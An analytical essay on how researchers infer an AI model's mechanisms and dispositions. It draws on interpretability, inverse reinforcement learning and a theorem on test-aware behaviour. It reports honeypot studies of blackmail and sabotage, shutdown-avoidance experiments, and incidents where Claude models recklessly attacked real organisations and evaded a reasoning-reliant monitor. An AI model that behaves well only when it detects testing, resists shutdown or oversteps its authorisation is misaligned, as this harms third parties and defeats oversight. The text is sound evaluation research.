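A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if only the first is true. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the right answer, but they compute different intermediate results.

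Interpretability researchers have two main ways to find out which method a network uses. They can look for a small part of the network, called a *circuit*, that gives the same answers as the whole, and then interpret its neurons. Or they can start with a possible method and look for neurons whose activity matches its intermediate results. To test the match, they replace the activity of those neurons with their activity on a different input, and check whether the network's answer changes as it should if the network uses that method.

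The network for XOR had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so Méloux and colleagues could check every possibility. They found many circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Both candidate methods they tried passed the replacement test perfectly, and each matched more than one set of neurons.

This is the same problem as mimicry in behaviour, but with internal measurements as the data. It is more surprising here because the researchers intervened on the network as well as observing it. But the networks were tiny and the tasks had very few possible inputs, so few results could rule out a wrong explanation. A larger task would provide more chances to rule explanations out, but it would also allow many more explanations than anyone could check.

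Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control what the network does, without requiring it to be unique. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it doesn't establish which method the network uses. Another is to adopt stricter tests. A third is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, which helps only if rival explanations predict different results on at least one of them.

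Two explanations can also both be true if they describe the network at different levels of detail, as McCracken and colleagues think the clock and pizza explanations do. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

### Behaviour and internal evidence together

Barez and colleagues rightly argue that two models with identical behaviour can work in completely different ways. But they go too far in claiming that, without looking inside, we can't tell a robust method from a shortcut until the model fails in use. Pfungst found Hans's shortcut without looking inside the horse, and tests with the shifted alphabets showed that GPT-4 relied on recall. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can often design a task on which that shortcut would fail. Internal evidence is more useful when nobody has thought of the shortcut, or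 when the situation that would expose it is too rare or dangerous to test.

Their survey also notes that interpretability researchers often judge an explanation by how plausible it seems and not by rigorous tests, and it calls better evaluation one of the field's most pressing problems. It adds that showing that a change inside a model alters its behaviour is much weaker than showing exactly which mechanism produces the behaviour, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

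Cherep and colleagues want more behavioural tests and see interpretability as a complement to them. A behavioural test can find a pattern worth explaining, and researchers can then examine the model's internals to learn how it produces that pattern.

This could work for the new grid puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's three examples. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, tended to produce similar activity. In a middle layer, the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for another puzzle with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely reduced the 73% figure.

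The model's activity contains information about the operation, but the model may not use it to produce its answer. Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting the activity for one puzzle towards the pattern for another operation. If the model then removed objects that it would otherwise have recoloured, that would be evidence that it uses the information. That result still wouldn't explain why the model so often solves only some of a puzzle's ten grids. To investigate that, researchers could compare its activity on the grids it gets right and the grids it gets wrong.

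## Can good behaviour in tests show what an AI system is disposed to do?

Before releasing an AI model, developers usually test whether it will do something harmful. For example, they may give it a fictional job in which blackmail would help it reach its goal. If it never blackmails anyone, they would like to conclude that it is disposed to behave well. A *disposition* is what something would do across a range of situations, including ones that never arise, so a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

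A test covers only a few situations, and several dispositions predict the same pass:

- The model behaves well almost everywhere.
- It behaves well in situations like those in its training, and the test is one of them.
- It behaves well when something suggests a test, but not otherwise.
- It would misbehave, but it missed the opportunity or lacked the skill to use it.
- It follows whatever instructions it gets, and the instructions in the test were harmless.

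All five make a pass likely, so a pass doesn't help us choose among them.

### Opposite aims, one choice

Researchers faced an older version of this problem in trying to infer aims from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* studied the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind optimal behaviour. The main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another.

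*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that agents act optimally, because people often don't. It describes an agent by its reward function and its *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into actions. Suppose an AI assistant finds a fault in its own work and can either report it or hide it.

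| Value of reporting | Value of hiding | How the planner chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Takes the highest value | Report |
| −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest value | Report |
| 0 | 0 | Reports whatever the values are | Report |

The assistant in the second row aims to hide faults but always chooses the action that serves this aim worst. Watching it in more situations wouldn't help, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves every choice the same. The third row shows the idea behind a more general proof. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour.

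Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first row to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the two rows are about equally simple, because the second needs only a couple of extra minus signs. They also argued, informally and without a proof, that explanations like the third row are simpler than any realistic account of a person, which would have to describe hundreds of specific biases.

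Someone who only wants to predict what the assistant will do can ignore the difference between the first two rows, since the assistants in both rows always act alike. The difference would matter if developers later improved the assistant's planning, because the assistant in the second row would then start hiding faults.

Further assumptions can narrow the set of possible aims. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, resolved the problem for agents with *entropy regularisation*, roughly a bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. For example, in a single choice, the probability of each action might be proportional to e^(value). If the assistant then reports 88% of faults and hides 12%, the ratio is about 7.3, which is close to e², so reporting must be worth about 2 more than hiding.

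We can work out the difference between the values from the frequencies, but not the values themselves, which could be 1 and −1 or 5 and 3. Even this requires our assumption that the agent tends to choose what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can't get such assumptions from observation alone. They think people must share them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

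### When a system can recognise a test

The assistants in the table act alike everywhere. Testers have more reason to worry about systems that act alike in tests but differently elsewhere. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) presents a theorem about such systems. If a system can respond to signs that it is being tested, then passing a finite set of tests shows only that it has one of the dispositions that would have passed. Some of those dispositions may lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

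In symbols, θ is a disposition, and π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that a system with that disposition does a after the exchange h, given the signal z. The signal can be anything that is more common in tests than in real use, such as a typical phrasing. H_E is the finite set of exchanges that can occur in the tests. Suppose two dispositions θ and θ′ satisfy

π_θ(a | h, z) = π_θ′(a | h, z)

for every action a, every exchange h in H_E and every signal z that occurs in the tests. Then

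P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

for every possible set of results D.

For any given signal, the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies. These probabilities are the same for both dispositions, so the products are equal. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 for every transcript, however many times the tests are repeated.

The theorem assumes that the tests are finite, that dispositions can depend on the signal, and that at least two possible dispositions agree in the tests and differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption, because the tests can't distinguish dispositions that agree in them, even if neither responds to signals. The signal makes the problem harder to fix because testers can't just copy the questions people ask in real use. The system may answer the same question differently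 when the signal is missing.

What tests can show therefore depends on the range of dispositions a model might have. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests. If it can only misbehave at random, in some fixed share of cases, that share is probably below 0.3%, because a model with a higher share would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But if the model might also misbehave only when the signal is missing, the 1,000 passes aren't evidence against that possibility. Likewise, a finite experiment was enough for Moore's sealed machines because the number of internal states was limited. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests could identify a disposition if the possibilities were very restricted, for example to systems that can't represent context, but large language models can represent context very well.

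Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. All the test layouts had visible guard rails, but only half of the later layouts did. In 100,000 test runs each, a cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that took shortcuts when there were few rails failed 0.008% of the time. In the later layouts, they failed 0.024% and 48% of the time, respectively. A tester who thought to remove the rails would have noticed the difference immediately. The theorem applies to a fixed set of tests, so testers can still design a better set if they suspect which signal the agent responds to.

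A second result limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and everything the system observes provides I bits of information about which one it is in. The probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most √(2I). With 0.02 bits, the difference can't exceed 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 percentage points would require less than about half a millionth of a bit. What the system observes includes the task itself, so the tests would have to be almost indistinguishable from real use.

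Testing is still useful because it can catch a model that misbehaves during a test. None of this implies that models that pass are hiding something. The theorem doesn't establish how probable the troublesome twins are. Because the likelihood ratio is 1, their probability depends on what we thought before the tests, and it might seem that ordinary training would rarely produce such a contrived disposition. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to respond differently depending on whether its instructions mentioned an evaluation, which shows that such dispositions are possible but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

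### Training on the test

Knowing how developers trained a model can help us judge which dispositions it is more likely to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training. They measured how often it misbehaved in *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The scenarios involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

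| Further training | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar honeypots | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last kind of training was the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It also needed about 1/28 as much text as the training in the row above.

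The two kinds of training that reached 1% had different effects elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots didn't improve the results of such audits, whereas the model trained on advice misbehaved least. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on honeypots, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

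Training a model on a test can therefore make passing it weaker evidence of a good disposition. Suppose a model with a good general disposition misbehaves in 1% of honeypots and a model with a bad one in 22%. Passing 20 honeypots without misbehaving then favours the good disposition by a likelihood ratio of about 120 to 1. After training on honeypots, a model with a bad general disposition may also misbehave in only 1% of them, in which case the same 20 passes favour neither disposition. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

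The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as actions, and there is some evidence for this. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the topic of the training can't explain the improvement by itself. But the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways too.

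Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This makes a change in the general disposition more likely than a habit of refusing one kind of temptation. But the audit is a finite set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every test they have and still do harm in some other situation.

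A small change to a scenario can reveal a narrow disposition. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name.

### Why did some models avoid shutdown?

Bad behaviour in a test rules out a disposition never to behave that way, but it doesn't show why the model did it. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some AI models had interfered with their own shutdown in a simulated task. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or the instructions might have been ambiguous, because the models had to solve some maths problems and the shutdown would stop them from finishing.

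A team at Google DeepMind tested these explanations by changing the instructions and running each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the step that would shut it down. Trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure, so the 7% in the table doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

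| What the team told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it permanently | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

A strong drive to survive should have been most obvious when the model faced permanent replacement, but it should also have appeared when the task was over and the model had no other reason to stay on. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of these versions too. These results are good evidence against a drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this setting.

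These results don't rule out a weaker preference for staying on. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. When the DeepMind team used Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. A model whose behaviour changes so much with the wording could have a mild preference that this task is too noisy to measure. Gemini's written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle, in a third of the failures without a warning and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with one. Those runs may not show how Gemini would respond to a shutdown it took to be real.

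One critic argued that the DeepMind team had explained the behaviour without removing the reason to worry about it. A system that is off can't finish its task, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. The critic held that the models had followed this reasoning and that the clearer instructions had merely outweighed it. A defender of the study agreed that models might reason this way about a particular task, but saw no evidence of a drive to survive that would carry over between tasks.

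Both sides accept the percentages but expect models to behave differently in new situations, so more runs of the same experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement. The critic thought that instructions about shutdown would stop only resistance to shutdown, and that models would find other unwanted ways to protect their goals. The defender was more hopeful that one general rule, placed above all other instructions, could prevent most of these behaviours. Researchers could test this by giving models such a rule and then offering them useful but unwanted actions that it doesn't mention.

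### An honest mistake or recklessness?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

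Anthropic at first thought that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, as their written reasoning suggested. It withdrew this explanation in a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident, and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had been reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' own accounts. One of its automated monitors had the same weakness, flagging about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it didn't.

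In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that the internet was simulated. Either an honest mistake or recklessness could explain this behaviour, but they predict different responses to better evidence. If the model was only mistaken, it should stop when there are clearer signs that the targets are real.

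Anthropic tested this by going back to points in the transcript, changing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real led it to acknowledge that the system might be real in about 88% of the continuations, compared with 11% without the change. But it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time in either case.

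This is evidence of recklessness, but it doesn't show that the model knew the truth. A model that writes that something might be real may still consider it very unlikely. When asked for a number at one point, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. An honest but overconfident model could also have gone ahead. When an inserted line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model was therefore not indifferent to whether the harm was real, but it didn't stop, or check properly, when harm was only possible.

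The evidence of bias can also be read in more than one way. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, so the model was able to recognise the signs. During the incident, however, it had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. But unlike the copies, it had just read that there was no internet access, and even an unbiased reader would have given that some weight. It is harder to excuse that the model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise.

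Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and wrote that the company was real. When asked, it usually answered that it had permission to attack. Changing the evidence for each belief separately gave a much clearer result than it did with Mythos 5.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
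| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The record of an established business works as a control because it shows that extra text alone doesn't stop the model. The model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, not on whether the company was real. This supports the explanation that the model made an honest mistake about permission. But it was also careless, since it questioned its permission only 1.5% of the time in reruns of key moments.

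In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped by itself when it recognised the name of a real company. A present-or-absent score would count this as good behaviour. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company name was made up, and always stopped when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. In reruns that began shortly after its original target went offline, the model always gave up if it had a clear way to abandon the task without a penalty. This suggests that it had kept going partly because the task was impossible and it had no clear way to abandon it.

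These reruns start from transcripts that already contain hours of hacking, which can affect what the model does next. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The rates therefore show how readily a model continues an attack, not how readily it would start one.

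To study that, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The newer models might be more careful on a real network, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5. The simulation can't easily show which, because it may contain signs that it is fake, such as messages supposedly from people that read as if a language model had written them.
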